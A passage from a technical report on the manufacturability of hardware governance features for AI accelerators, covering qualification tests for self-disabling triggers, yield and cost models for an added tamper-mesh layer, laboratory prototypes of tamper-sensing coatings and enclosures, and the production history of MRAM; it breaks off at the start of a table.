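The test can only rule out failure rates above these limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a buyer has to plan for the rate the seller can demonstrate. At 3,600 failures a year per million chips, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could lose one almost every day. Over five years it could lose 1.8% of its chips, a loss equal to nearly all of the extra cost that Petrie and Aarne's typical buyer would accept. JEDEC warns that projecting failure rates usually takes larger samples than qualification does.

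The last row of the table matters most because a false trigger may not follow the Arrhenius formula. Possible causes include a dip in the supply voltage, a static discharge during maintenance, a jolt in transport, a cosmic particle that flips a bit in the trigger circuit, a software error, moisture that changes the capacitance of the mesh, and cold that weakens the battery. Keeping a chip in a steady oven at 125 °C makes none of these more frequent, and most never occur there. Even some ordinary wear-out mechanisms don't speed up with heat. *Activation Energy* explains that hot carrier injection gets worse as the temperature falls.

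Shauly gives an example from another JEDEC standard in which 5,000 chips ran for 48 hours at raised temperature and voltage. Two failed, one from a gate insulator fault and one from a metal particle. The test had accelerated the first fault about 470 times and the second only about 40 times. Following the method in JEP122, Shauly calculates a failure rate for each mechanism and adds them. The insulator contributes about 18 failures per billion device-hours and the particle about 209, for a total of 227 (his slide has 266, apparently by mistake). The fault that the test accelerated least therefore makes up over 90% of the total. In a self-disabling chip, a trigger with no temperature acceleration would likewise dominate the calculated failure rate.

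Oven test results can also be misleading in the opposite direction. If the tamper sensor treats unusual heat as an attack, all 231 chips may trigger their tamper response at 125 °C, and the result wouldn't show how they behave in normal use. The supplier would have to switch off that sensor for the life test and test it separately.

A suitable programme would first list every route by which the feature could fire, then stress each one separately: voltage dips, static discharge, shock, humidity, cold, sudden loss of power. For particle strikes, JESD47 allows either accelerated beam tests on three units or at least a million device-hours of system testing. During these tests, a recorder could replace the antifuses or the charge, so that one unit can fire a thousand times and engineers can learn how close each sensor normally comes to its threshold, which is much more informative than a count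 of zero accidental firings. The destructive part needs separate tests on samples to find the strongest pulse that never sets it off and the weakest that always does. The German industry association ZVEI (2015) describes a comparable approach for car electronics, in which suppliers choose between the standard stress tests, longer ones, and a validation of the chip's robustness.

Rare and unforeseen causes of false triggers appear only in large numbers of chips under real conditions. Without accelerated testing, a supplier needs about 92,000 chip-years with no false triggers to show at 60% confidence that the rate is below 10 a year per million chips. No laboratory could provide this, but large AI developers could by running 100,000 accelerators for 11 months with the sensors active and the destructive part disconnected. A single false trigger would raise the requirement to about 202,000 chip-years,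 or two years for the same fleet.

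## What yield models predict for an added step

Qualification deals with chips that work when they leave the factory, but a new step also ruins some chips before that point. To estimate how many dies the added metal layer with the mesh of fine wires will ruin, a foundry needs the area of the die and the number of extra defects the layer brings.

### Two formulas for die yield

The simplest model treats defects as points that fall at random on the wafer, each killing the die it lands on. The share of working dies is then given by the Poisson model:

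Y = exp(−A·D0)

Y is the die yield, A is the die area in square centimetres, and D0 is the defect density. The product A·D0 is the average number of chip-killing defects on one die, and Y is the chance that a die has none. "Exp" means *e* raised to the power in the brackets.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch that leaves ten defects on one die costs one die, not ten, so the same D0 does less damage. UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing* illustrates this with a wafer of 22 dies, of which 12 work when the defects are scattered and 17 when they are bunched together. The negative binomial model allows for this:

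Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter, α, is small when defects are strongly clustered. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) estimates it from the number of defects on each die as mean² / (variance − mean). Once α reaches about 10, the two models predict practically the same yield.

According to Leachman, the Poisson model is accurate for dies of up to about 0.25 square centimetres with fewer than one expected defect each, but it underestimates the yield of large dies. The negative binomial model is better for large dies if α is known, but foundries seldom publish it. Leachman considers the Poisson model good enough at almost any die size for estimating the effect of a small change in defect density at one step, which is the only effect considered here.

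### One more layer on a large die

Each of the two main dies in NVIDIA's B200 measures about 8 square centimetres. A D0 of 0.10 is realistic for a leading process that has settled down: Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports 0.09 for TSMC's N7 three quarters after volume production began, and 0.10 to 0.11 for N5 in August 2020. Suppose the mesh adds 0.005 defects per square centimetre:

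- before: exp(−8 × 0.100) = exp(−0.80) = 44.9%
- after: exp(−8 × 0.105) = exp(−0.84) = 43.2%
- relative loss: 1 − exp(−0.04) = 3.9%

The added layer ruins about one in 25 of the dies that would otherwise have worked. On a chiplet of 0.5 square centimetres, it ruins one in 400.

| Model | 8 cm² die, before and after | Relative loss | 0.5 cm² chiplet, before and after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
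| Poisson | 44.9%, 43.2% | 3.9% | 95.1%, 94.9% | 0.25% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 51.0%, 49.6% | 2.8% | 95.2%, 95.0% | 0.24% |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 55.6%, 54.3% | 2.2% | 95.2%, 95.0% | 0.24% |

The smaller losses in the lower rows depend on the assumption that the new defects cluster on dies that existing defects have already ruined. Adding the new defects to D0 in the negative binomial formula builds in this assumption. A mesh made on its own machines would have defects unrelated to those of the other layers, and the loss would return to nearly 4%, which is the safer figure for planning.

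Whether 0.005 is a reasonable guess depends on how well the foundry knows the layer. If a D0 of 0.10 came equally from 80 mask layers, each would contribute 0.00125 and ruin 1% of the large dies, so 0.005 is four times the average. A close copy of an existing metal layer might have a lower defect density, especially if its wires are wide and far apart, because small particles can't break or bridge them. A new material could have a much higher defect density at first, and at 0.05 the layer would ruin a third of the otherwise good dies.

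Petrie's off-switch adds about 0.5% to the die's area, or 0.04 square centimetres, and adds no new layer. Even if every defect in that area were fatal, the yield loss would be 0.4%.

### Disabling faulty cores

Makers of AI chips can sell some dies that have defects, because an accelerator contains many identical cores and they can switch off a few bad ones during testing. The full design of NVIDIA's H100 has 144 cores, and the main server version uses 132.

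If such cores cover 60% of an 8 square centimetre die and D0 is 0.10, only defects in the other 40% are fatal, because a die very rarely has more than 12 bad cores. The yield rises from 45% to exp(−0.32), or 73%.

If a security circuit inside a core is faulty, the factory can still save the chip by disabling that core, as long as nobody can later turn the core back on without the security feature working. A faulty security circuit in a path that all the cores use makes the whole chip unusable.

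A mesh made from a single wire winding over the whole die stops working if the wire breaks anywhere. Disabling the core under the break doesn't make the die sellable, because an attacker could drill through that core to reach the wiring of its neighbours. In this example, mesh defects therefore reduce the number of sellable dies by 3.9%. The reduction would be 1.6% if a mesh defect above a core could be handled by disabling that core.

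A designer could lay two interleaved wires and accept a die if either one works. If the wires broke independently, both would fail on only about 0.15% of dies, though a single large particle can break both at once. Nearly 8% of the chips would ship with half the protection, and the parties to an agreement would have to decide whether they trust such chips. The same question arises for any feature whose value depends on complete coverage.

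### Losses that the formulas miss

Both formulas cover random loss, which comes from particles and flaws that could land anywhere. Systematic loss has a cause that recurs in the same place or at the same time, such as a film that is always too thin at the edge of the wafer. Parametric loss consists of chips that have no broken parts but are too slow or leak too much current to sell.

Systematic loss is often the larger problem. Leachman and a colleague surveyed factories of five chip companies in 2002 and 2003 and divided the yield losses for eleven products into systematic and random. Systematic losses were larger for eight of them. The products came from nodes between 350 and 130 nanometres, so the exact shares are a poor guide to N3, but several of the causes could easily apply to an added layer. Edge loss was the most common. Whole films peeled off, sometimes because cleaning was too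 aggressive, and seemingly harmless changes to water or solvents made yields collapse.

Leachman handles such losses by multiplying the random yield by a separate factor, which has to be measured. For a large die, this factor can easily matter more than the rest of the calculation. A standard wafer holds about 64 dies of 8 square centimetres. If the mesh peels at the rim and ruins three of them, the loss is almost 5%, more than the random loss in the worked example.

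Parametric loss depends on how much chips vary. In one example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a factory ships only about 30 of 100 chips, and even those differ in quality. Suppose chip speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%, and 16% of chips miss the target speed. If the mesh's capacitance slows every chip by 1%, the share that misses rises to 25%. Even if the seller lowered the target or sold the slow chips for less, the harm would exceed that of the extra defects, and D0 would not measure it.

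The tamper sensor has a parametric yield too, because no two meshes are electrically alike. A factory that accepts units within three standard deviations of the average rejects 0.3% of them. If it accepts only those within two, so that the sensor can use a tighter alarm threshold, it rejects 4.6%. Measuring each mesh at the factory and storing its own reference value would avoid much of this trade-off but would add another step to testing.

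### What a failure costs on the wafer and in the package

For an ordinary chip, the overall yield is the product of the wafer, die, packaging and test yields. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) points out that this multiplication doesn't work for multi-chip products, whose manufacturing flow is more complex. One package combines parts of very different value, and the cost of a failure depends on how many of them are already in the package.

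Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* provides the prices. The memory costs $2,900, the packaging $1,100 and the logic dies less than 15% of the total, or roughly $900. Epoch AI assumes that nobody can recover the dies or the memory from a package that fails its test, and puts the packaging yield somewhere between 65% and 95%. At 80%, the middle of that range, the money spent on each package that reaches an added last step is:

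- memory and logic: $2,900 + $900 = $3,800
- with the share lost in earlier packaging failures: $3,800 ÷ 0.80 = $4,750
- with the packaging itself: $4,750 + $1,100 = $5,850

If the added step then ruins 1% of the packages, the loss adds $5,850 × (1 ÷ 0.99 − 1), or about $59, to the cost of each good accelerator. Losing 1% of the dies on the wafer adds about $11, because the logic is cheap and no other parts have been attached yet. The 3.9% die loss from the mesh adds $46, which is still less than the 1% package loss adds.

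The gap widens when packaging is scarcer than logic dies, as Epoch AI found it was in 2025. A designer can make up for lost dies by buying more wafers, but a lost package means one fewer accelerator to sell. Epoch AI calculates a gross margin of about 80%, which implies a price near $32,000, so losing 1% of packages would cost around $320 in sales for every accelerator made. Memory is also becoming a larger part of the value lost with each package. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

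The same arithmetic applies to a guarantee processor in its own chiplet. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) divides the cost of everything in the package by the product of the bonding yields, one for each die after the first. Adding a chiplet worth a few dollars therefore adds another bonding step that can ruin the whole package. That risk depends on how well the plant knows the bonding method. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) calculates that a design with 60 chiplets costs 1.62 times as much to package as a single large die when the bonding yield is 99%, but only 1.28 times as much when bonding is nearly perfect. TSMC has reported nearly perfect bonding, and spare connections can help to achieve it.

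*CATCH* (2025) breaks assembly yield into the success of each connection, the alignment of each die and, where flat surfaces bond directly, the absence of particles. Particles are a further weakness of chips bonded face to face, because silicon is so stiff that a tiny particle can hold a large area apart. A mesh in a separate cover would avoid this if it were glued on and needed only a few contacts. With 20 contacts, a failure rate of one contact in 2,000 ruins 1% of packages, while a die with 100,000 connections has the same loss if only one connection in ten million fails.

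Packaging houses can reduce late scrap by testing each part before joining it to the others. They could build the mesh into the cover, measure it, and discard a faulty cover at a loss of a few dollars. Earlier tests help less with features that nobody can fully test. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes the accuracy of die tests in its model, because some defective dies pass as good and go into packages. A self-destruct circuit that testers can't fire is a likely source of such dies.

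### Masks and processing

The layer is cheap to process, and the dies it ruins cost far more than the processing. Applied Materials, an equipment maker, says its technique for avoiding extra passes of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most expensive kind, saves about $50 a wafer, in figures that SemiAnalysis discusses. That is 0.3% of the $17,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a B200 wafer, and a mesh of wide wires could be made with older, cheaper tools.

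Masks are a fixed cost, so their cost per chip depends on how many chips are made. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* puts a full mask set at over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7 nanometres and close to $40 million at 3 nanometres, where a chip needs more than 60 masks. A 3-nanometre mask therefore costs at most about $670,000 on average, and masks for the upper metal layers should cost much less. Two masks for the mesh, at the average cost, would add $1.33 to each accelerator in a run of a million and $133 in a run of 10,000. Petrie's batch-specific keys would need one new mask per batch, which would add up to $7 a chip for batches of 100,000.

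In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithographer Harry Levinson gives an extreme example: new electronics for the American B-2 bomber. Only 19 of the bombers exist, and the price of a mask set is significant even for a military budget when it covers only 19 chips and some spares. But many buyers now worry more about waiting for masks than paying for them, an executive of the mask maker Photronics explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*.

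### How fast a new step improves

Engineers have to test each yield correction on new wafers, so the time needed to process a wafer limits how quickly a new layer can improve. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7-nanometre production began, Leachman says factories take 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average, and the best take 0.8. At the average rate, the added mesh would delay each wafer by only two or three days if it needs two masks. In *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, van Gerven (2025) gives 120 days as the typical total for a 2-nanometre wafer.

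If testing the dies and tracing the faults takes another month, a full learning cycle lasts 150 days, which allows 2.4 cycles a year. A correction that changes a mask adds about ten days. Engineers can try several corrections at once, but they can't tell whether any worked until those wafers are tested. The Japanese foundry Rapidus promises to process wafers in 50 days instead of 120, and urgent lots in 15. With the same month for analysis, 50 days would allow four or five cycles a year, but Rapidus doesn't plan mass production until 2027 and has not yet shown this speed at volume.

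A team can avoid the wait by running short loops. A two-mask mesh on otherwise blank wafers takes a few days to make, so if measurement takes about another week, the team could complete about 25 cycles a year. The foundry can also set aside wafers that are finished except for the top layers, and try out the mesh on real transistors without starting from bare silicon. Neither shortcut works for a change at the bottom of the chip, because the foundry still has to add all the wiring above it before anyone can test a complete die. This is a strong reason to put a new sensing layer as high in the chip as possible.

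Once production is under way, defect density can fall very quickly. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* uses a figure of 1.27 defects per square centimetre for N5 in risk production. At that density, the Poisson model predicts that about one in 26,000 dies of 8 square centimetres would work. By August 2020, defect density had fallen to a twelfth of that level.

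Older factories reduced yield loss more slowly. In Leachman's survey, it shrank by an average of 4.4% a month at 350 nanometres, 4.0% at 250 and 6.5% at 180, and the rates ranged from 1.5% to 12%. If defects in the mesh began at 0.05 per square centimetre and fell at the 180-nanometre average, they would reach 0.005 after 34 months. At the fastest rate in the survey, this would take 18 months. These rates describe whole processes of the late 1990s and are only a rough guide to a single layer today, but no comparable recent figures for single layers are public.

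Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC names production volume and product variety as the main drivers of this improvement. A special accelerator for a few customers offers neither. If engineers cut the mesh's defects from 0.005 to 0.004 per square centimetre, the yield of the 8 square centimetre die rises from 43.2% to 43.5%. To distinguish this rise from chance at the usual 95% confidence, they need about 160,000 dies from before the change and as many from after it, or about 2,500 wafers for each group. Epoch AI's estimate of at least 4.5 million Blackwell accelerators implies over 200,000 wafers, so NVIDIA's main product could easily supply this evidence. A special version of 20,000 accelerators would need only about 1,000 wafers in all.

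Inspecting the mesh directly takes far fewer wafers than inferring breaks from dead dies, because engineers can count the breaks. However, inspection misses faults that leave no visible mark. Factories tend to neglect these faults, as one participant told Leachman: "We work on the problems that we can see."

A new layer can also benefit from earlier experience. TSMC used its short-lived N10 node largely for yield learning, and defects on N7 then fell faster than on any earlier node, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*. Leachman advises factories to spread major material changes over time, and describes one factory that introduced copper wiring between two nodes to avoid facing every problem at once. The mesh's yield would probably improve fastest if the mesh were added to an established node, in a design that several chip companies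 share. A rule requiring it on every accelerator would provide the wafers needed for learning, but would also expose the whole supply to the poor early yields.

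## Laboratory prototypes and test chips of security features

Laboratories have built working prototypes of several security features similar to those in the governance proposals, mostly to protect smart cards, payment equipment and military electronics. They have made coatings from which a chip derives its key, films and shields for the back of the die, and covers for whole circuit boards. None of these prototypes has a published qualification for volume production on an advanced node. When the researchers name their process, it is 250 or 130 nanometres, more than twenty years behind the leading edge.

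Good results are also easier to get from a laboratory sample than from a product, because its makers can pick the best specimens, adjust the circuit by hand and repeat a measurement that went wrong.

### A key from a sprayed coating

*Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) describes a level 3 feature built at Philips Research. The team sprayed chips with a hard coating of aluminium phosphate containing particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide. The particles have random sizes, shapes and positions, so the coating's capacitance varies from place to place in a way that nobody can plan or copy. Whenever the chip needs a key, it measures the coating from below and computes the key from the result, so it never stores the key. Damage to the coating changes the key.

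Each chip had 31 comb-shaped sensors in its top metal layer, each 0.12 millimetres on a side. The selected sensor set the speed of an oscillator, and a counter recorded how long 1,024 oscillations took. The chip subtracted the count it got with no sensor connected and scaled the result using a reference sensor, which cancels most of the effect of temperature and supply voltage. The other 30 sensors gave three bits each, for a 90-bit fingerprint.

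Tuyls and colleagues measured 36 chips. The spread between chips was about 19 times the noise in a single reading. Two fingerprints from the same chip differed in fewer than four bits, while fingerprints from different chips differed in half their bits on average. Correcting the errors uses up some of the information, so at best about 66 bits of key remain. For a 128-bit key, the usual minimum today, they calculate that the fingerprint needs 174 bits, which requires 58 sensors.

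Those 58 sensors would take up only 0.1% of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die. But if each sensor detects only damage directly above it, covering the whole die would take about 56,000 sensors of 0.0144 square millimetres each, and they would compete for space with the wires that distribute power. The coating would also need thousands of openings for the solder bumps. Tuyls and colleagues left open whether the technique could work on the back of a chip.

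Advanced foundries routinely use titanium nitride, but this coating is full of loose particles, which they spend heavily to keep out of their factories, so it would need a separate production line. The sprayed layer varied enough in thickness that the team had to correct each chip's readings. The team set the boundaries between bit values from a single batch, and the paper includes no figures for yield or ageing. The lack of ageing data is more worrying for a governance feature, because a key that drifts after three years of running hot would disable an honest owner's accelerator.

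Philips spun the work out in 2008 as Intrinsic ID, which Tuyls co-founded. The company's main product derives keys from the random start-up state of ordinary on-chip memory rather than using the coating. Key-generating circuits of this general kind are now in extensive commercial use, especially in small connected devices, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024). The version that reached volume production was therefore at level 1, which any foundry could make. Unlike the coating, a key from memory cells doesn't reveal whether someone has interfered with the rest of the chip, which is the property that matters most here.

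### Films and shields on the back of the die

The back of a conventional die has room for a protective layer, but the circuits on the other side cannot easily check that the layer is still there. *A Structure for Protection of Security-Sensitive ICs against Attacks through Silicon Backside* (Amini, TU Berlin, 2021) presents another level 3 feature, which uses light for this check. A diode in the circuit emits infrared light, to which silicon is largely transparent. The light crosses the silicon, reflects off a thin film on the back and returns to detectors at different distances from the diode. Because the film's reflectivity depends on the angle of the light, the ratios between the detector currents form a pattern. Damage to the film changes this pattern, so the chip can detect it by storing the original pattern and comparing later readings with it.

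Amini tested the idea on two chips from a 250-nanometre process, each with about two square millimetres of circuitry. One film was titanium between two layers of titanium dioxide, and the other was silver between two layers of indium tin oxide, a transparent conductor. Amini measured the detector currents without the film, with it, and after removing it, and repeated the series on three days. The changes in current agreed well with the reflectivity the model predicted.

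Most of the difficulties arose because silicon is a poor light source. Driving a transistor hard enough to emit sufficient light damaged its gate, so Amini replaced the transistor with a separate diode surrounded by a guard ring. The experiment shows that the detectors respond to the film, but the measurements relied on external instruments connected by long cables, so the chips did not yet check themselves.

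The titanium film is more realistic for a foundry than silver. Chip factories already deposit titanium by sputtering, the method Amini used, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a target and onto the wafer. Sputtering works at room temperature, so it doesn't harm the finished circuits. Silver would have to meet the foundry's contamination rules.

The optical check would be harder to transfer than the film. On a die 0.3 millimetres thick, Amini's farthest detector sits 1.29 millimetres from the source, and the light reflects halfway between them. Even if each source covered the full circle out to that reflection point, an 8 square centimetre die would need about 600 sources, each with its own detectors. Heat would also interfere, because a diode's leakage current roughly doubles with every 10 °C and is about 64 times as large at 85 °C as at 25 °C. A chip could measure this current with the light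 off and subtract it, but a small light signal is hard to read on top of a large, fluctuating current. On nodes that bring in power from the back, such as Intel 18A, metal wiring would block the light completely.

CEA-Leti, a French microelectronics institute, took an electrical approach at level 4. A metal track winds across the whole back of the die between two polymer layers, and a circuit measures its resistance. A change in resistance can trigger the deletion of secret data. CEA-Leti's *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* (2017) describes the shield as patented and "demonstrated to be effective", but not yet integrated into products. eeNews Europe's *Chip security shield blocks backside hacks* reports the institute's claim that the shield adds little cost and needs only a few extra steps, all of them standard in packaging. That is plausible for the track itself, since packaging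 houses routinely pattern metal on polymer, but the claim comes from the developer and concerns small secure chips.

Any such track needs a connection to the circuits on the front. Amini rules out through-silicon vias, vertical metal connections that pass through the die, because they are too expensive. A European patent, *Backside Security Shield* (2022), does use them, deriving a fingerprint from the electrical properties of the vias and of metal on the back of the chip. A patent doesn't require a working sample, so it is no evidence that anyone has made this. The cost objection is weaker for AI chips, because the memory stacks beside an accelerator already contain such vias and a few dollars matter much less on a $6,400 product than on a smart card.

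In 2021, CEA-Leti announced a different package called ChaXa. CEA-Leti's *Integrated circuits get two-in-one protection against hardware attacks* (2021) describes a layer of ferrite particles on the chip's surface that weakens electromagnetic signals in both directions, so that outsiders can neither read the chip's emissions nor disturb its calculations. The package also has an active part for detection. CEA-Leti's *Highly secure packaging for off-the-shelf & future ICs* presents ChaXa as suitable for both existing and new chips, which would let designers protect an existing chip without a new tape-out. Ferrite contains iron, one of the most harmful contaminants in a wafer factory, so the layer should be applied in a packaging plant.

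### A cover for a circuit board

The most thorough tests concern a level 5 feature. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) built a cover for a board 14 centimetres square, using the flexible printed circuits that many companies make for ordinary electronics. The cover is 0.243 millimetres thick and has five copper layers. Sixteen electrodes on one layer cross sixteen on another, forming 256 crossings with a capacitance of about 50 picofarads each. Manufacturing differences change these values by less than 0.3%, and the cover's key comes from those differences.

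The circuit compares neighbouring crossings in pairs, which cancels the large common part and makes such small variations visible. This leaves 128 values. At start-up the circuit measures each of them ten times, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and derives the key. It then keeps measuring while the device runs and erases the secrets if a value moves too far. It consumes 0.6 watts.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers. Each cover has 128 values that carry about 5.2 bits of information each, or roughly 665 bits in total, far more than a key needs. At room temperature, the error rate was at most 0.1% per value. Up to 12% of starts would therefore contain at least one error, so the device needs an error-correcting code to avoid locking out its owner. If the errors were independent, six or more would occur in only about one start in 200 million. Temperature changes are the greater danger because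 they shift many values together.

To compensate for drift between −20 and +60 °C, the range tested, Immler and colleagues had to divide the measurements into coarser steps. This reduced the information from 5.2 to 4.2 bits per value, which was still plenty. But they tested only three covers, all with the same circuit board and none in its final, sealed form. By the reasoning behind JEDEC's sample of 231 chips, three passes give 90% confidence only that fewer than 54% of covers would fail.

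The ageing test involved drying covers at up to 110 °C, exposing them to 90 °C at 85% humidity, drying them again, and repeating the cycle several times. Most values returned to within 30 points of the original, and one step of the key is about 500 points wide. The exceptions were in flaps that were loose during the test but would be held by glue or resin in a finished device. The measuring circuit was not aged. The suggested remedy for a cover that drifts too far is to derive a new key in the field. Under an AI agreement this would be delicate, because someone both sides trust would have to confirm that the cover was intact when the new key was derived.

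Circuit-board makers already have the materials and tools to make the cover, and no chip factory is involved. Yield still limited the design. Some manufacturers offer lines only 25 micrometres wide, but Immler and colleagues chose 100 because finer lines over such a large area are more likely to break or short-circuit. Under the Poisson model, for 90% of 196-square-centimetre covers to have no fatal defect, the defect density must be below 0.0005 per square centimetre. That is about a two-hundredth of the value for a mature leading-edge chip process, but wide lines make it achievable.

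Older commercial enclosures suggest that data centres would benefit from a cover that needs no battery. IBM's 4765 security module, which Immler and colleagues examined, has a sensing envelope that a battery must power from the factory onwards. The module's specified operating range is only 10 to 35 °C. Heat or vibration in transit can set off a false alarm, so such modules usually travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. These precautions are practical for a plug-in card but hardly for racks of accelerators. The batteryless cover can be shipped switched off, although repairing the board underneath destroys the cover.

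### Defence research programmes

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded a programme to develop and demonstrate split manufacturing, as its *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* explains. The contractors included Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry that the designer doesn't fully trust makes the transistors and the lowest wiring. A trusted factory with older equipment then adds the upper metal layers. The advanced foundry never sees the complete circuit and so cannot easily copy it.

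This is relevant to the tamper mesh, though it isn't a governance feature. A foundry that refuses to add a mesh on its own line could ship finished wafers to another factory to have it added on top. *TetrisLock* (2025), a paper on protecting quantum circuits, notes in its review of the field that the upper layers usually don't need such an advanced process. It also mentions stacked designs in which a trusted foundry makes a "control" layer and an advanced foundry makes the "computation" layer. A guarantee processor on its own die would fit this arrangement well.

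Researchers have shown on test chips that handing chips from one factory to another partway through manufacturing works. An abstract reproduced by SemiWiki describes 130-nanometre chips that changed factories after the first metal layer, with a "negligible" effect on speed and area. Splitting there is demanding because the second factory has to align its wires with the smallest ones on the chip. A mesh above the last standard layer could be much coarser. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) questions whether the simple form of the technique is secure enough and finds its effectiveness fundamentally hard to evaluate. Those doubts concern hiding a design from the first factory, so they don't apply to using a second factory to add a mesh.

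The commercial problems are probably larger than the technical ones. The second factory would receive wafers worth about $17,000 each to add a layer worth a small fraction of that, and someone has to bear the loss when it spoils one. If yields fall, each factory can blame the other unless they have agreed on test structures to measure at the handover. The second factory must also handle the 300-millimetre wafers used at the leading edge, while many older factories work with 200-millimetre ones.

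DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported two ideas closer to the governance proposals. Its SHIELD programme, announced in 2014, aimed to develop a "dielet", a chip 0.1 millimetres on a side that would cost less than a cent and that a manufacturer could insert into another chip's package. The dielet would hold a key and sensors that record tampering, so that a buyer could check whether a part was genuine. It is a tamper-evident, level 4 feature. It could help inspectors identify an accelerator, but it could not switch one off because it has no electrical connection to the chip it accompanies.

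The other programme, VAPR, was meant to produce electronics that destroy themselves on command. In 2015, the research company PARC demonstrated a chip on a sheet of glass with stress built into it, as in the toughened glass of a phone screen. A small heater on the glass triggered the break, shattering the chip into thousands of pieces. This is a very convincing way to disable hardware, but an accelerator on such a substrate would also have to survive packaging and then years of heating and cooling without breaking, and a single demonstration provides no evidence of that. Replacing part of the silicon with glass would also change manufacturing much more than adding any mesh would.

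### What a hot die would do to these layers

The prototypes protected chips that give off very little heat. The table applies the B200's heat flow, 75 watts per square centimetre, to each design as if it lay on the back of the die. The thickness of the mineral coating comes from Tuyls and colleagues, and that of the board cover, counting only its insulation, comes from Immler and colleagues. The other thicknesses and all the conductivities are assumptions based on typical values.

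| Layer on the back of the die | Thickness (micrometres) | Conductivity (watts per metre and kelvin) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical film with titanium | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 °C |
| Mineral coating with particles | 6 | 1 | 4.5 °C |
| Metal track between polymers | 10 | 0.2 | 38 °C |
| Stressed glass | 100 | 1 | 75 °C |
| Flexible board cover | 129 | 0.2 | 480 °C |

The optical film would hardly affect cooling, and a good thermal design could compensate for the effect of the mineral coating. CEA-Leti's shield would need polymers that are thinner or more conductive than ordinary ones, and each change of material requires new tests of adhesion and cracking.

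Immler and colleagues leave room for a heat sink under their cover, so the cover does not touch the die. Its large area also helps to spread the heat. If 1,200 watts spread evenly over the cover's 196 square centimetres, the temperature difference across the insulation would be about 40 °C. That is still too much, since the heat would first have to get from the chip to the cover, and a server board often carries several accelerators. An enclosure for AI hardware would therefore need liquid cooling, with pipes passing through openings in the wall. The mesh would have to protect those openings without triggering a false alarm each time a pump causes vibration.

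## The production record of new materials and layers on the die

No leading-edge AI chip is known to have been produced with a layer that serves only security. The specialty technologies that TSMC lists for 2025 include radio circuits, display drivers, image sensors and several kinds of memory, but no protective layer. Smart-card chips often carry a mesh, but their designers draw it in ordinary metal layers. The evidence therefore has to come from layers that foundries added for other reasons.

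Embedded magnetic memory is the best precedent for features such as nanothermite or a reflective film, because foundries had to add a new material to the die. Capacitor layers are the closest match for a tamper mesh, since both spread thin metal across the chip's upper wiring. Backside power delivery is a far bigger change than any mesh, but it was introduced on the class of process that AI chips use. Antifuses need no new material, but their history shows how long even a familiar circuit takes to move to a new node.

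### Making a magnetic memory cell

Magnetic memory (MRAM) stores each bit in a tiny pillar containing two magnetic layers separated by an insulating film about a nanometre thick. Current passes more easily when the layers are magnetised in the same direction. Resistive memory (RRAM) stores a bit by opening or closing a conducting path through an oxide. Both sit in the wiring above the transistors and keep their data without power.

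Foundries wanted alternatives to flash memory, the usual choice, because flash became hard to shrink below about 28 nanometres. Flash needs 12 or more extra masks, while TSMC's MRAM needs two to five, according to SemiWiki's *32Mb Embedded STT-MRAM in ULL 22nm CMOS Achieves 10ns Read Speed*. Wang (2017), of Headway, a TDK company, put flash at about 20 masks below the 28-nanometre node.

To make the cells, the foundry starts with a wafer that already has its transistors and lowest wires. It polishes the surface, because a bump taller than the insulating film would ruin a cell. Then it sputters on the magnetic stack, which can have more than 30 films with different crystal structures.

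Next the foundry cuts the stack into pillars. The usual etching method uses a plasma to turn the unwanted film into a gas, which pumps carry away, but cobalt, iron and platinum hardly form gases at temperatures that a chip can withstand. The foundry therefore has to knock the atoms loose with a beam of ions. Some of these atoms land on the side of the pillar, where a trace of metal across the insulating film is enough to short-circuit the cell. Engineers clean the sides by tilting the beam, then seal the pillars before air and moisture corrode them.

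After the cells are made, the wiring above them is added at about 400 °C. At that temperature, atoms move between the cells' thin films and weaken the magnetism. Cells lower in the die spend longer at this heat. TSMC places its cells between the first and fifth metal layers, before most of the wiring is made. A mesh at the top of the die would avoid nearly all of this heating.

Soldering, the last step, exposes the chip to 260 °C for up to 90 seconds, which can flip the magnets and erase whatever the factory has written. TSMC made the magnets harder to flip, but this means that writing takes more current. Outside magnets can also flip the cells. To protect them from the field of a phone's wireless charger, TSMC adds a magnetic shield 0.3 millimetres thick to the package, according to SemiWiki, so the new material on the die required a new part in the package. On an accelerator, such a shield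 would lie between the chip and its cooler.

### How long magnetic and resistive memory took

The last column of the table gives the number of steps from the memory's node to the newest node TSMC had in volume production at the time, along TSMC's sequence of 28, 20, 16, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The 22-nanometre node counts as a variant of 28, and 12 as a variant of 16.

| Memory | Added material and masks | First public milestone | Qualified | First volume product | Years elapsed | Generations behind |
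|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
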